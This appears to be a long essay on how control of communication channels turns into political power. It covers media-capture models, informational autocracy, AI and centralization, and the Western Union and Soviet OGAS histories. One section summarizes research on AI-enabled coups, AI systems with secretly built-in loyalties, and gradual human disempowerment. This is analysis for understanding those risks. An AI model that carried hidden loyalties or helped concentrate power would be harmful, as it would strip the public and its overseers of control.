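The historian Yuval Noah Harari expected a small group to gain power. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), he treated democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. A democracy distributes information and decisions among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship concentrates them in one place. With twentieth-century technology, nobody at the center could process everything fast enough. Harari gave this as one reason the Soviet Union made far worse decisions than the United States.

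He thought AI might soon reverse this advantage, because machine learning works better with more data. A government that puts all its information about a billion people into one database will get much better algorithms than a government that respects privacy and has only partial information about a million. He wrote that the main handicap of authoritarian regimes in the 20th century "may become their decisive advantage in the 21st century".

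Better algorithms do not guarantee better decisions, however. Forty years earlier, Nora and Minc had written of the planned economies of Eastern Europe that when a government stifles what people want to say, the information it receives from below becomes "only the mirror image of its own desire". Faster computers cannot correct a report that someone falsified out of fear. Harari's article suggests that a government might avoid this problem by no longer relying on reports. He imagined a North Korea that makes its citizens wear bracelets to record their blood pressure and brain activity, including when they look at a picture of the leader. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether surveillance can measure what people refuse to say.

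Harari wrote that surveillance let surprisingly few Israeli soldiers control about 2.5 million Palestinians in the West Bank, but he acknowledged that surveillance also leads to mistakes. In October 2017, Facebook's translation software mistranslated a laborer's "good morning" as "hurt them", and Israeli forces arrested him before they realized the error.

In 2018 Harari also assumed that AI would probably always obey its human masters. He was less confident in *Nexus* (2024). According to SuperSummary's summary of the book, a dictator can't frighten software the way he can frighten officials, and a system that controls what he hears could turn him into a puppet. Deccan Herald says that in this version of the argument, the concentration of information is "a mixed bag for totalitarian regimes". The newer version is more cautious but harder to test, because either a stronger or a weaker dictator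 would fit it.

### The prediction that control would fail

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Technologies of Freedom* in 1983, long before most people had heard of the internet (Technology Liberation Front, *Ithiel de Sola Pool's "Technologies of Freedom" Turns 30*, 2013). American law then left print largely alone, required telephone companies to carry everyone's calls, and made broadcasters apply for licenses. Pool expected text to travel increasingly by electronic means, and he feared that lawmakers would then regulate it like broadcasting. Reason's *Liberating Electronics* summarizes his view as "freedom is a great friend of technological advance; regulation is its enemy".

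Pool did not think that freedom would win automatically. He wrote that it flourishes when the means of communication are dispersed and easily available, as printing presses and microcomputers are. Central control is more likely when they are scarce and controlled by a monopoly, as large networks often are. He also wanted the law to extend the constitutional freedom of the press to electronic media, to make networks connect with one another, and to require any company with a monopoly on the wires to carry all messages regardless of content.

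Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo recall in *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?* that by the mid-1990s many people regarded the internet as unlike anything before it. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, made a prediction without Pool's conditions in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996). He dated it 8 February, the day President Bill Clinton signed a law that restricted indecent speech online.

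Barlow argued that governments would fail to control the internet, mainly because people could now copy and distribute any creation of the mind "infinitely at no cost" and because online identities have no bodies against which governments could use physical force. He listed seven countries, including China, Russia and the United States, that were putting up "guard posts at the frontiers of Cyberspace". He wrote that these might work for a short time, but not in a world that would "soon be blanketed in bit-bearing media".

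Barlow accepted in the declaration that governments would continue to rule "over our bodies". This concession weakens his argument, because it leaves governments with power over everyone who uses the internet and the engineers who keep it running. Police can still arrest people for what they write online, or order a telephone company to disconnect a cable.

Clinton himself made a similar prediction about China in his *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* (8 March 2000). He asked Congress to grant permanent normal trade relations to China, which was about to join the World Trade Organization. The number of Chinese internet addresses had risen from 2 million to 9 million in a year, and he expected it to pass 20 million in 2000. He said that "liberty will spread by cell phone and cable modem", and compared China's crackdown on the internet to "trying to nail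 Jell-O to the wall".

His speech also contained an argument that did not depend on the internet. As people left state-run firms, the Chinese government would no longer be everyone's employer, landlord and shopkeeper, so it would have fewer ways to control them. Clinton said that joining the trade organization did not guarantee political reform, but he also said that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand" in a knowledge economy. These two views are hard to reconcile. In the Jell-O remark he claimed only that China would be unable to control the internet, which could be true even if China remained a one-party state.

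### Cheap copying and scarce attention

Barlow's argument, and to a lesser extent Pool's, depends heavily on the cost of reaching the public. When presses are expensive, their owners can decide who publishes. They lose this power if everyone can publish for free. Wiener's argument about expensive media supports the same conclusion.

But cheap publishing doesn't give readers more time. Suppose a million people each publish one post a day, and a reader has time for 50. She sees one post in 20,000, and someone or something has to choose which. If ten times as many people publish, she sees one in 200,000. Harari called Google, Facebook, Baidu and Tencent "attention merchants", because they give away services and resell their users' attention to advertisers. He thought the data they collected was worth more than the advertising revenue.

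Both sides could be right, because they are talking about different kinds of control. Cheap copying weakens control of carriage, since a blocked message can often take another route, but it also makes selection more important. The remaining dispute is whether selection will spread out as well. Friends, newsletters and thousands of small websites can all recommend things to read. If readers use a mixture of them, nobody has much power over what most people see.

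Harari expected readers to depend on very few sources. He wrote that the top results of a Google search already defined "truth", and that people were losing the ability to find information independently. He gave no measurements for either claim. Zittrain's point about viruses suggests that readers may also come to depend on few sources because an open network attracts junk and fraud too, and they may welcome a company that filters them out.

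### Law and technology

Whether writers were optimists or pessimists does not predict whether they thought law or technology decides the outcome. Barlow and Pool were both hopeful about technology, but Barlow thought law could not govern the internet, while Pool thought bad laws could ruin technology's promise. Nora and Minc feared private control of networks and wanted the state to prevent it.

Nora and Minc doubted that technology alone decides much. They pointed out that the Gestapo had worked rather efficiently in occupied France without connected electronic files, while Sweden, which had the richest files of any country, was in little danger of becoming a police state. They argued that the outcome depended on whether a society had many independent groups that could oppose one another. Two examples can't establish this, and the comparison leaves out what the Gestapo might have done with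 Sweden's files.

Pool and the French officials had similar views on some practical questions. They all wanted networks to connect with one another, so that no company could shut out its rivals. But Nora and Minc also wanted a ministry of communications, publicly controlled satellites and a government plan for data banks. Pool was much more worried about what governments would do with such powers.

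Harari proposed regulating the ownership of data. He admitted this would be much harder than regulating land or factories, because data can be in many places at once and anyone who has it can copy it endlessly. Barlow had counted on the same ease of copying to defeat governments. Harari also considered letting governments take over the data, which would curb the companies, but he warned that people might be no better off under governments that were too powerful.

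These differences affect how to interpret the evidence. If a government successfully censors the internet for decades, that counts against Barlow and Clinton but not against Pool, who warned that regulation could spread to electronic media. If a few companies dominate a network with common protocols that is open to everyone, neither Nora and Minc's remedy nor Pool's conditions were enough. A dominant company losing its position to a newcomer would fit Wu's Cycle but count against the view that automation makes such positions permanent.

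## Theory: how control of a channel becomes power

The writers from Wiener to Harari described several ways that control of communication can lead to power, often vaguely enough to fit more than one outcome. Economists and political scientists have modeled some of these, so readers can see which assumption produces the result and what happens when that assumption changes.

### What it costs to silence the press

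Media capture occurs when a government or private interest controls news outlets through payment, ownership or threats. Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, asked when a government that can't censor the news can still get outlets to stay silent. In their model, a politician in office is either good or bad, and voters can't tell which on their own before the election. If the politician is bad, journalists may find proof. The politician can then offer each outlet something in return for dropping the story. Voters remove the politician only if at least one outlet publishes it.

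A government can offer a media owner favorable policy instead of cash. Until 2003 the FIAT group controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers, and Besley and Prat point out that a government could help FIAT by restricting car imports from Asia.

Suppose that one of four outlets would earn 10 from the story if it published alone, and that outlets publishing together would split the 10 equally. To silence all four, the politician has to pay each of them 10, or 40 in total. Each would earn only 2.5 if all four published, but an outlet that expects the other three to stay silent can refuse the offer, publish alone and earn the full 10. Paying only three would waste the money, because the fourth would tell the voters.

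Besley and Prat also allow for the cost of getting a benefit to an outlet. If the politician has to spend τ for every 1 that the outlet receives, it is worth buying the whole press when

*n* × τ × *a* ≤ *r*

where *n* is the number of independent outlets, *a* is what one would earn by breaking the story alone, and *r* is what staying in office is worth to the politician. Let *a* be 10, *r* be 50 and τ be 1. Four outlets cost 40, so the politician buys them. Six cost 60, so all six publish. Five cost exactly 50, which leaves the politician with nothing to gain either way.

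The transfer cost matters as much as the number of outlets. If strict laws force the politician to pay indirectly and τ rises to 2, even three outlets are too expensive. But a tariff might be worth 10 to a newspaper's owner and cost the politician 2, since the public pays for it. At that rate, 20 outlets cost only 40. This is why Besley and Prat expect newspapers that belong to large industrial groups to be easier to influence than independent ones.

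Media capture protects bad politicians from voters. If half of all politicians are bad and journalists find proof against 60% of those, voters remove 30% of the people in office when the press is free and none when it is captured.

Besley and Prat compared this with data from 88 countries. Where the top five newspapers had more than 75% of the market, the head of government had been in office for an average of 10.8 years, versus 5.3 elsewhere. They caution that this doesn't show cause and effect, because a leader who stays longer also has more time to put friends in charge of newspapers. Their evidence from Peru is more direct, because the intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos kept records of his bribes in the 1990s. He paid the media about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians, which suggests he thought the media were the greater threat.

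The model partly supports the expectation that cheap publishing would spread power. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a story worth 10, so the outlets together expect to earn 6. If an outlet costs 0.5 to run, 12 can survive, which is more than the politician can afford to buy. If it costs 2, readers alone can support only three. The politician can buy those, and the prospect of bribes then attracts two more, because each bribed outlet gets the full 10 instead of a share of it. The country ends up with five newspapers that all suppress the story, so counting titles would make its press look healthier than it is.

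Some of the model's assumptions are too hopeful:

- Journalists who have proof can always convince the public, because nobody can invent news. Software that produces convincing false stories in large numbers would weaken this protection, since voters might not know which report to believe.
- The politician can offer rewards but cannot make threats. Montesinos did both. Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, describe how he stripped a television owner of his Peruvian citizenship, after which the rules against foreign ownership did the rest.
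- Every outlet has the story. When Besley and Prat let outlets spend different amounts on reporting, the politician had to pay only those that had found the proof. A thousand small websites offer little protection if only three newsrooms can investigate a ministry.

Besley and Prat also mention research in which more outlets can increase bias, for instance because readers want news that confirms their beliefs. In that case, competition still makes the press harder to buy, but it may not make the news more accurate.

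### Many outlets behind one ranking system

In the model, one outlet that publishes the story informs every voter. This no longer holds if most people find their news through a single ranking system, such as one company's feed. Even if six outlets publish because the politician cannot afford to buy them all off, the feed's owner can put the story where hardly anyone will look. The politician therefore needs to buy off only that owner.

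The price of burying a story may also be much lower on a feed than at a newspaper. A newspaper that drops its best story loses the 10 it would have earned, but a feed always has another post to fill the gap. If that post would earn the owner 9, burying the story costs the owner only 1, though the politician was willing to pay up to 50.

The best counterargument is that users might find out that the owner buried the story and leave. If there is a 10% chance of this and it would cost the owner 1,000, the expected loss is 100, which is more than the politician can afford to pay. But this risk deters the owner only if users have another service to go to and can tell what happened. Since a suppressed story is hard to distinguish from one that failed to spread by chance, the chance of discovery may be well below 10%.

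Competition between feeds would restore much of the original protection. If three companies run feeds, each can gain by showing what the other two hide, so the politician has to pay each of them enough to offset that gain. Newsletters, group chats and readers who go straight to a newspaper's website help in the same way. The protection therefore depends on the number of independent routes by which a story can reach the public, which may be much smaller than the number of outlets.

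None of this helps much against a government that can block a service or jail its owner. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, also by Prat, acknowledges that even the strictest limits on ownership cannot stop a powerful enough autocrat from capturing the media.

### How many votes a source could move

A politician who controls the news still has to change how people vote. In *Media Power*, Prat (2018) defines a media organization's power as its ability to make voters choose differently than they would with unbiased reporting. He then works out the most power an organization could have, given where people get their news.

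His calculation uses attention shares. A source's attention share for one voter is 1 if the voter uses only that source, 1/2 if the voter uses two sources, 1/3 if three, and so on. Its overall attention share, *a*, is the average over all voters, including zeros for those who never use it.

Suppose candidate B would win a share *s* of the vote if all reporting were fair. A source then does everything it can for candidate A, and wins over a fraction *a* of the voters, whatever they would have done otherwise. B's share falls to (1 − *a*) × *s*. The source can produce a draw if this equals 1/2, which happens when *s* = 1 / (2(1 − *a*)). In a fair election, B would then have led A by 2*s* − 1, which simplifies to

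power = *a* / (1 − *a*)

The index can't go above 1, which it reaches when the source has half of all attention.

*Where do people get their news?* (Kennedy and Prat, 2019) gives an example with six news sources. A third of voters watch only the first television channel. Another third watch the second channel and read the first newspaper. The remaining third read the second newspaper and use two websites.

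| Source | Voters reached | Attention share | Power index | Largest lead it could turn into a draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First television channel | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 75% to 25% |
| Second television channel, first newspaper | 1/3 each | 1/6 each | 1/5 each | 60% to 40% |
| Second newspaper, two websites | 1/3 each | 1/9 each | 1/8 each | 56% to 44% |

All six sources have equally large audiences, but the first channel is four times as powerful as either website because its viewers use no other source. If its owner also bought the first newspaper, the two outlets' combined attention share would be 1/2 and the index would reach 1.

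Regulators have used this kind of measure. In 2017 the European Commission cleared 21st Century Fox's proposed purchase of the broadcaster Sky because it saw no threat to competition. Britain's competition authority also looked at shares of news consumption, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. It found that the merged company and its sister newspapers would have about 10% of the public's attention, and recommended approval only if Fox sold Sky News. By Prat's formula, a 10% share could at most turn a result of about 56% to 44% into a draw, so a merger can matter for elections even if it doesn't raise customers' bills.

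Prat's index is an upper limit. He deliberately makes the pessimistic assumptions that the owner cares only about winning the election, voters don't suspect anything or change channels, and other sources don't respond. An owner does less damage if another owner backs the opposing candidate. The 2015 working version of *Media Power* derives the simple formula by assuming that each voter remembers only one news item, so the attention share is the chance that this item came from the biased source. If voters remember everything, they can weigh the biased source against their other sources, and in Prat's example of seven outlets, no single outlet has any power.

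Kennedy and Prat also consider the case where only a fraction of voters are naive, meaning that they take the news at face value. The formula stays the same, except that this fraction multiplies *a*. If a quarter of voters are naive, the first television channel's index falls from 1/2 to 1/11. An index of 1/11 is enough to overturn a lead of about 54% to 46%.

Much therefore depends on how many voters are naive, and the evidence on this is poor. Prat used an estimate of how many votes Fox News moved when it spread across American cable television to infer that fewer than 9% of voters were naive. A different estimate for the same channel implied that more than 80% were. If the first figure is right, the power of the largest American media groups is roughly a tenth of the upper limit, but if the second is right, it is close to the limit.

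Prat writes that a news aggregator that can freely alter its algorithm can influence voters as much as any other source. If everyone got all their news through one feed, its attention share would be 1, and it could overturn a lead of 67% to 33% even if only a quarter of voters were naive. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Prat advises extreme caution about such figures, because what people see on Facebook depends on their own choices and their friends as well as on the company's algorithm. A feed's real power is presumably between that of a cable company, which passes on what others make, and that of a broadcaster.

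### Why a ruler may prefer manipulation to terror

Guriev and Treisman argue that many recent autocrats survive mainly by convincing the public that they are competent, even though a dictator can ignore or falsify election results. They call such rulers informational autocrats, and their examples include Alberto Fujimori in Peru, Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Vladimir Putin in Russia.

The formal model in *A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) assumes that citizens cannot see directly whether their leader is competent. They judge from their own living standards, state propaganda, and what a better-informed elite says through independent media. If they conclude that the leader is incompetent, they overthrow him. The leader can spend money on propaganda, censorship, police, or buying off the elite, but this leaves less money for improving living standards.

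Rational citizens can still be fooled in this model. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all leaders are competent. Every competent leader produces good news, and half of the incompetent ones manage to fake it. Of 100 leaders, 50 competent and 25 incompetent ones would then present good news. A citizen who sees good news is right to think that the leader is probably competent, but she will be wrong about a third of these leaders. If only incompetent leaders need to shoot protesters, however, she can infer from a single public shooting that her leader is incompetent. The violence may frighten her, but it also destroys the reputation for competence that was keeping the leader in office.

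Guriev and Treisman support this with data on leaders who took power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years. Of those who started in the 1980s, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who started in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% of those who started in the 1970s to 16% of the 2000s group. Human rights groups now watch more closely, so the real decline in violence may be even larger.

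These figures show that violence fell, but not that manipulation replaced it. Guriev and Treisman list other likely causes, including rising education, international pressure and the declining appeal of authoritarian ideologies after the Cold War. Violence may also have become less necessary for reasons unrelated to the news.

The theory does not require automation either. Lee Kuan Yew, an early example, managed Singapore's private newspapers long before social media existed. Automation would mainly change how much censorship and propaganda cost. It might also help rulers manage the elite, who are the hardest to fool. In the same paper's survey data, highly educated people in authoritarian states are more critical of the government than others and more aware of censorship. A system that ranks articles separately for each reader could keep independent articles easy to find for the few who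 already read them, while showing them to almost nobody else. The elite would then have less to complain about, and the public would still not hear from them.

Living standards limit how far control of communication can protect a ruler. *How Modern Dictators Survive*, an earlier model by Guriev and Treisman, finds that incompetent dictators stay in power as long as economic shocks are not too large. Their reputations can even improve while people get poorer, but a severe crisis gives citizens evidence of incompetence that propaganda cannot offset.

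A ruler who fails to persuade the public may also go back to force. Guriev and Treisman think this may have happened in Turkey, where the government detained tens of thousands of people after the 2016 coup attempt. Controlling communication is then an easier way to keep power than force, but a ruler who loses that control doesn't necessarily lose office. In Guriev and Treisman's model, an exposed dictator still has the police, whereas in Besley and Prat's model, a politician whom the press exposes has to leave.

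### Moving knowledge to the center

A ruler or company that controlled every message might still not know enough to run everything. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it concerns a particular place and moment. A shipper who knows about a half-empty boat can use it today, but a planner might not hear about it until it has sailed. Prices let people act on such knowledge without anyone collecting it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why.

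Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI weakens Hayek's case because it can record local knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads and process far more information in one place than any human planner could. Harari's claim about dictatorships is a political version of the same argument.

Their model concerns the right to make decisions within an organization. One of their examples, according to Goldfarb in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, is a café chain. A manager may know which mornings are busy and which customers complain. If she cannot pass this knowledge on, head office does better to let her decide how much milk to order. Once software has recorded it, head office can use the knowledge without her. Head office also has more reason to invest in better software, because an improvement helps every café, while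 anything the manager learns may help only her own. The advantage grows if data from different cafés are worth more together than separately.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They consider the early evidence largely consistent with these predictions. They add that centralized economic power can lead to centralized political power, and they discuss conditions that would still favor decentralization.

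Goldfarb accepts that this could happen but thinks the opposite is also possible. Head office also has knowledge that is hard to copy, such as how to run marketing and supply chains, and much of what a franchise café does is already written down in a manual. AI could give the café's owner the skills of head office and remove the reason for belonging to a chain. Goldfarb also expects AI to spread widely, as personal computers and mobile phones did. By late 2024, 40% of American adults aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI. He thinks competition between several AI models, and rules that permit open ones, would limit how much power the developers could gain.

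Both sides propose a plausible mechanism, and the model doesn't show which is stronger. That depends on whether the knowledge that is scarce today is mostly in the branches or at head office, which probably differs between industries. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms supports conclusions about Hayek and planned economies. A state has to cope with reports falsified out of fear, which are less of a problem for a café chain.

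In this argument, communication mainly carries knowledge upward, but it has a larger role in one of Goldfarb's own examples. He notes that Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provides software for online shops, coordinate huge numbers of small sellers who make their own business decisions. But Amazon also determines which sellers a customer sees first. A seller can choose her own products, prices and suppliers and still lose most of her income when the ranking changes. Business decisions can therefore be spread among more people while control over what customers see becomes more concentrated, so Goldfarb's reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig does not fully answer the worry about communication systems.

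### Rulers who need fewer people

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply Wiener and Mumford's point about obedient machines to coups. Soldiers and officials can stop a coup by refusing to take part, unless AI systems can do their work. The paper describes three dangers: leaders could deploy AI systems loyal to them personally, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others trust, or a few people could get exclusive access to abilities such as advanced cyberattack.

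*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose power without anyone planning it. Companies and governments replace people with AI one step at a time because it is cheaper or better, and each replacement makes the state less dependent on its citizens' taxes, labor and military service. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), attributes to Kulveit and his colleagues the view that the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from what people want, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

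Most of this does not depend on communication. An army of drones that obeyed one person would give that person power even in a country with a free press, and workers nobody needs can't gain much by striking, even if they have good access to the news. Communication matters in two narrower ways.

Control of a communication channel affects whether the people who carry out a ruler's orders can refuse together. Suppose ten officers receive an illegal order. The first will refuse whatever the others do, the second will refuse if she knows that one officer has, the third if he knows that two have, and so on. All ten refuse if the news travels, but only the first refuses if the ruler's system blocks that officer's message. This follows the logic of the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold models of crowds. The ruler gets the other nine to obey without replacing anyone, so controlling the channel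 can partly substitute for replacing people.

Automation also reduces the number of people needed to run the channel. Suppose that hiding a story at a large media company requires 300 employees to stay silent, and that each has a 1% chance of telling a rival. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody talks is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If only five people know, it is about 95%. Real employees influence one another, which could make the first figure too low or too high. An owner can also choose five people for their loyalty much more easily than 300. This argument depends less on future technology than any other argument about replaceable people, because changing a ranking system already takes only a few engineers.

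Automation removes one restraint on rulers, and the result depends on how many others remain. An AI system may not do what its owner wants, as Wiener feared, and its developers can train it to refuse illegal orders. A ruler who dismisses soldiers comes to depend on other people, such as chip suppliers, engineers and power station staff. Rivals may also have AI of their own. And not all states that need their citizens less treat them badly. Oil revenue reduced the Norwegian government's need for taxes without ending democracy, although Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, and many other oil states have remained autocracies.

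The two works also differ on who gains power. In a coup, a small group takes power from everyone else. In gradual disempowerment, presidents and company directors may end up as unable to change course as anyone else, much as Mumford imagined. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They observe that one group can have control while another has lost it, and that people can lose control through disruption without any AI gaining it. Gradual disempowerment would therefore concentrate power only if some people kept control while most lost it.

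Even then, concentration alone would not permanently disempower people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a sequence in which AI first takes over important decisions, people lose real influence as a result, and finally they have no realistic way to regain it. People who hand decisions to a machine may still be able to replace it, overrule it or change the law.

The models of capture and manipulation concern the last of these steps. Voters can break up a company or replace a government only if they learn what it has done and can organize a response, and both require a channel that the company or government does not control. Unless people can see the harm for themselves, whoever monopolizes the channel can hide the case for ending the monopoly. A steel monopoly does not give its owner this power, because newspapers are still free to criticize it.

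## Historical cases: a telegraph monopoly and two attempts at government by computer

A model can show why someone would want to control a communication channel, but not how long they could keep control of it. In the United States, two private organizations dominated telegraph traffic and national news for decades without any computers. The Soviet and Chilean governments later tried to build computer networks to manage their whole economies, an idea close to Dubarle's governing machine, but neither government finished its network.

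### Western Union and the Associated Press

The Western Union Telegraph Company began in 1851 and grew by buying smaller companies. By 1866 it had absorbed its main rival and controlled more than 90% of the telegraph industry, according to *Rehearsal for Media Regulation* (Blondheim, 2004). New York newspapers founded the Associated Press (AP) in 1846, and by 1867 it was a coalition of regional press associations. Blondheim calls Western Union and the AP the first two private national monopolies in America. People at the time called the pair "a double-headed monopoly".

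Western Union and the Associated Press (AP) had an exclusive contract and shared headquarters offices in New York, according to Revolutions in Communication's *Three monopolies that built the telegraph*. AP newspapers got cheap telegraph rates and agreed not to support a competing telegraph company. A new telegraph company therefore had trouble winning newspapers as customers, and a new news agency had to pay more than the AP to send the same story. A new newspaper needed the AP's news, but in 1900, 278 of the AP's 603 original members had the right to object if a local competitor applied to join.

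Few Americans sent telegrams, but almost everyone who could read saw the AP's news in the morning or evening paper, though most had never heard of the AP. A reader who compared two newspapers might have been reading the same dispatch twice. The AP also protected Western Union from criticism in the press, but not completely, since Congress debated the monopoly for more than thirty years.

The most serious accusation against the two concerns the presidential election of 1876, in which early results favored the Democrat, Samuel Tilden, over the Republican, Rutherford B. Hayes. Some of the events are well documented. Early on the morning after the election, John Reid, managing editor of the strongly Republican *New York Times*, hurried to Republican headquarters and reported that AP dispatches gave Florida and Oregon to Hayes, as Hoogenboom recounts in *Disputed Election*. Reid then went to a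 Western Union office with telegrams urging Republicans in the disputed states not to concede, and charged them to the newspaper's account, according to The Reconstruction Era's *Counting the Vote in 1876*. Any customer could have sent the same telegrams, so none of this required a monopoly.

There is also good evidence of the AP's bias. Blevins summarizes Blondheim's finding in *News Over the Wires* that the agency cultivated an appearance of objectivity while its coverage strongly favored Hayes.

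The rest is less certain. According to Lasar (2011), during the dispute in Congress Western Union secretly gave leading Democrats' telegrams to the AP's general agent, who passed the information to Hayes's camp with advice. Western Union said it kept all messages strictly private. Lasar names the agent as Henry Nash Smith, but other writers identify him as William Henry Smith, a close friend of Hayes. History News Network reports that Western Union leaked a telegram to the *New York Times* to keep Hayes from conceding, but Lasar writes that Democrats contacted the newspaper themselves.

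The accusation is plausible because Western Union kept a copy of every telegram, and anyone with a contact inside the company could see it. The Union Pacific railroad also believed that someone was watching its telegrams in Western Union's New York offices, according to notes hosted by Stanford University. A few years after the election, the press published telegrams from the company's files. American Heritage says they showed that Democrats had tried to bribe the state boards that decided which votes counted. But congressional committees had obtained telegrams from Western Union by subpoena, so the publication doesn't prove that the company leaked them.

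Nobody can say whether any of this changed the result. A special commission voted eight to seven to award every disputed electoral vote to Hayes, who won by a single electoral vote. Biased news could have decided a contest that close, but so could the bags of money that, according to American Heritage, Republican emissaries carried south. The case is therefore weak evidence that control of the telegraph changed what people did.

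The telegraph monopoly is much better evidence that such control can last. Congress passed a Telegraph Act in 1866. Its aims were limited, but Wolff, in *The Telegraph Act of 1866*, considers the debate behind it a bold response to a monopoly of unprecedented size. A later campaign to put the telegraph under the Post Office failed, according to ETHW's *Western Union*, which describes the telephone as the more serious threat to the company. In 1879 Western Union and the Bell company signed a contract that gave telegraphs to Western Union and telephones to Bell (Hochfelder, *Constructing an Industrial Divide*, 2011). This protected Western Union's existing business but left the growing one to Bell, whose successor AT&T then became a monopoly itself.

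The AP lost its position separately. Rival news services started in 1907 and 1909, and the Justice Department forced Western Union to offer them equal rates. In 1945 the Supreme Court struck down the rules that let AP members shut out local competitors, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Collaboration and Competition in Information and News During Antitrust's Formative Era*. That was 79 years after Western Union absorbed its main rival. Neither better technology nor the law was enough alone, since the telephone did not open the AP to new members.

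### How the Soviet Union came to accept cybernetics

Soviet newspapers began attacking cybernetics in 1950. The science editor Boris Agapov ridiculed Wiener and American "thinking machines" after seeing a *Time* cover story about a computer, and other critics copied and embellished his accusations. Libraries withdrew Wiener's *Cybernetics* from general circulation. A 1954 philosophical dictionary called cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience" that turned workers into extensions of the machine (Peters, 2012, *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*), though Wiener himself had warned about much the same treatment of workers.

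The army still wanted computers, and the historian Slava Gerovitch writes in Nautilus that the government condemned Western military computing while secretly paying for its own. To avoid suspicious words, engineers called computer memory "storage" and information "data". In 1952 Anatoly Kitov, a military engineer, found a copy of Wiener's book in a secret library and decided it was serious science. He and two well-known mathematicians wrote a defense of cybernetics, but a leading philosophy journal published it only in 1955, after Stalin's death. By 1961 the Communist Party had adopted cybernetics in its program as a tool for building communism.

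This alarmed some Americans. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an assistant to President Kennedy, warned that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would bring "a tremendous advantage" and that self-teaching computers might be managing whole industries by 1970. Peters quotes an American who wrote in 1965 that computers could strengthen "totalitarian control" by making a fully centralized administrative network feasible. Harari made a similar argument in 2018, and Soviet history is an early test of it.

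### Glushkov's plan for a national network

In 1959, Kitov proposed a network of computer centers that the Ministry of Defense would build and run for both military and civilian use. His report also sharply criticized the ministry for neglecting computers. He lost his job and his Party membership. In *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, Boris Malinovsky (2010) attributes this punishment to officials' fear of losing power, but the criticism alone might have been enough to provoke it.

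Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up the idea in 1962 with the support of Alexei Kosygin, then first deputy prime minister. The project became known as OGAS, from the Russian for an all-state automated system of management. Malinovsky's book includes an account that Glushkov dictated in January 1982, and it describes the design:

- About 100 main computing centers in large industrial cities would exchange data over high-capacity lines.
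- Some 20,000 smaller centers at ministries and enterprises would collect economic information and connect to the main ones.
- An authorized user could consult the system's data bank from anywhere in the network after an automatic identity check.
- Mathematical models would use the regular flow of data to help manage the economy.

Glushkov also wanted electronic money, but the president of the Academy of Sciences persuaded him to leave it out as too controversial.

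He estimated the cost at 20 billion rubles over three five-year plans. He expected the first 5 billion to pay for itself within five years and the whole program to bring in at least 100 billion. He called this estimate conservative, but nobody ever tested it. He told Kosygin that the project would be more complicated than the space and nuclear programs combined. According to New East Digital Archive, the network would have needed about 300,000 operators.

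A government commission removed the economic models from the plan. Then Vadim Starovsky, the head of the Central Statistical Department, objected that Lenin had started his department and that it was already doing its job well. In response, the government gave the project to his department to rework. Two years later it passed to Gosplan, the state planning agency, which spent another two years producing a decree under which every ministry would build its own system and the systems would, in theory, be connected later.

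News of ARPANET, the American research network that went online in 1969, revived the plan. The Politburo, the Party's highest committee, discussed it in autumn 1970 while Kosygin and the Party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, were away. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, described a poultry farm where a computer played music whenever a hen laid an egg, and suggested automating the other poultry farms first. The Politburo approved a network of computing centers but rejected the economic models and the powerful new state committee that would have run the system. Two years later, Glushkov learned that Garbuzov had warned Kosygin the Party's Central Committee would use the new state committee to monitor Kosygin's decisions.

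Glushkov was not a neutral witness. He dictated this account in a hospital shortly before he died, and he suspected that the CIA had helped turn Soviet leaders against computers. But historians have found rivalry between institutions in other records too. In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters (2016) blames "unregulated competition among self-interested institutions" and contrasts it with the state subsidies and collaborative research that produced ARPANET. He concludes that the capitalists behaved like socialists and the socialists like capitalists. The comparison is a little unfair to the Soviet planners, because ARPANET connected research computers and did not threaten to take decisions away from any government department.

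Gerovitch describes the ministries as "separate fiefdoms" that built incompatible systems and used them to protect their own power. This produced an enormous amount of paperwork. About 4 billion documents a year circulated through the Soviet economy in the early 1970s, and about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, roughly 3,000 for every citizen. A factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to produce an ordinary flat iron. Local officials altered figures to make their results look better.

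Other writers emphasize practical problems. Hughes (2018), in *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance*, calls the Soviet project "ludicrous" in retrospect because computers were scarce, a single plan took years of data collection, and everyone knew that enterprises reported useless figures. The Times Higher Education review *How Not to Network a Nation* describes the design as complex and rigid, unlike the flexible American network. A catalog note from RAND, an American research organization, reports that Glushkov himself called an overall network premature.

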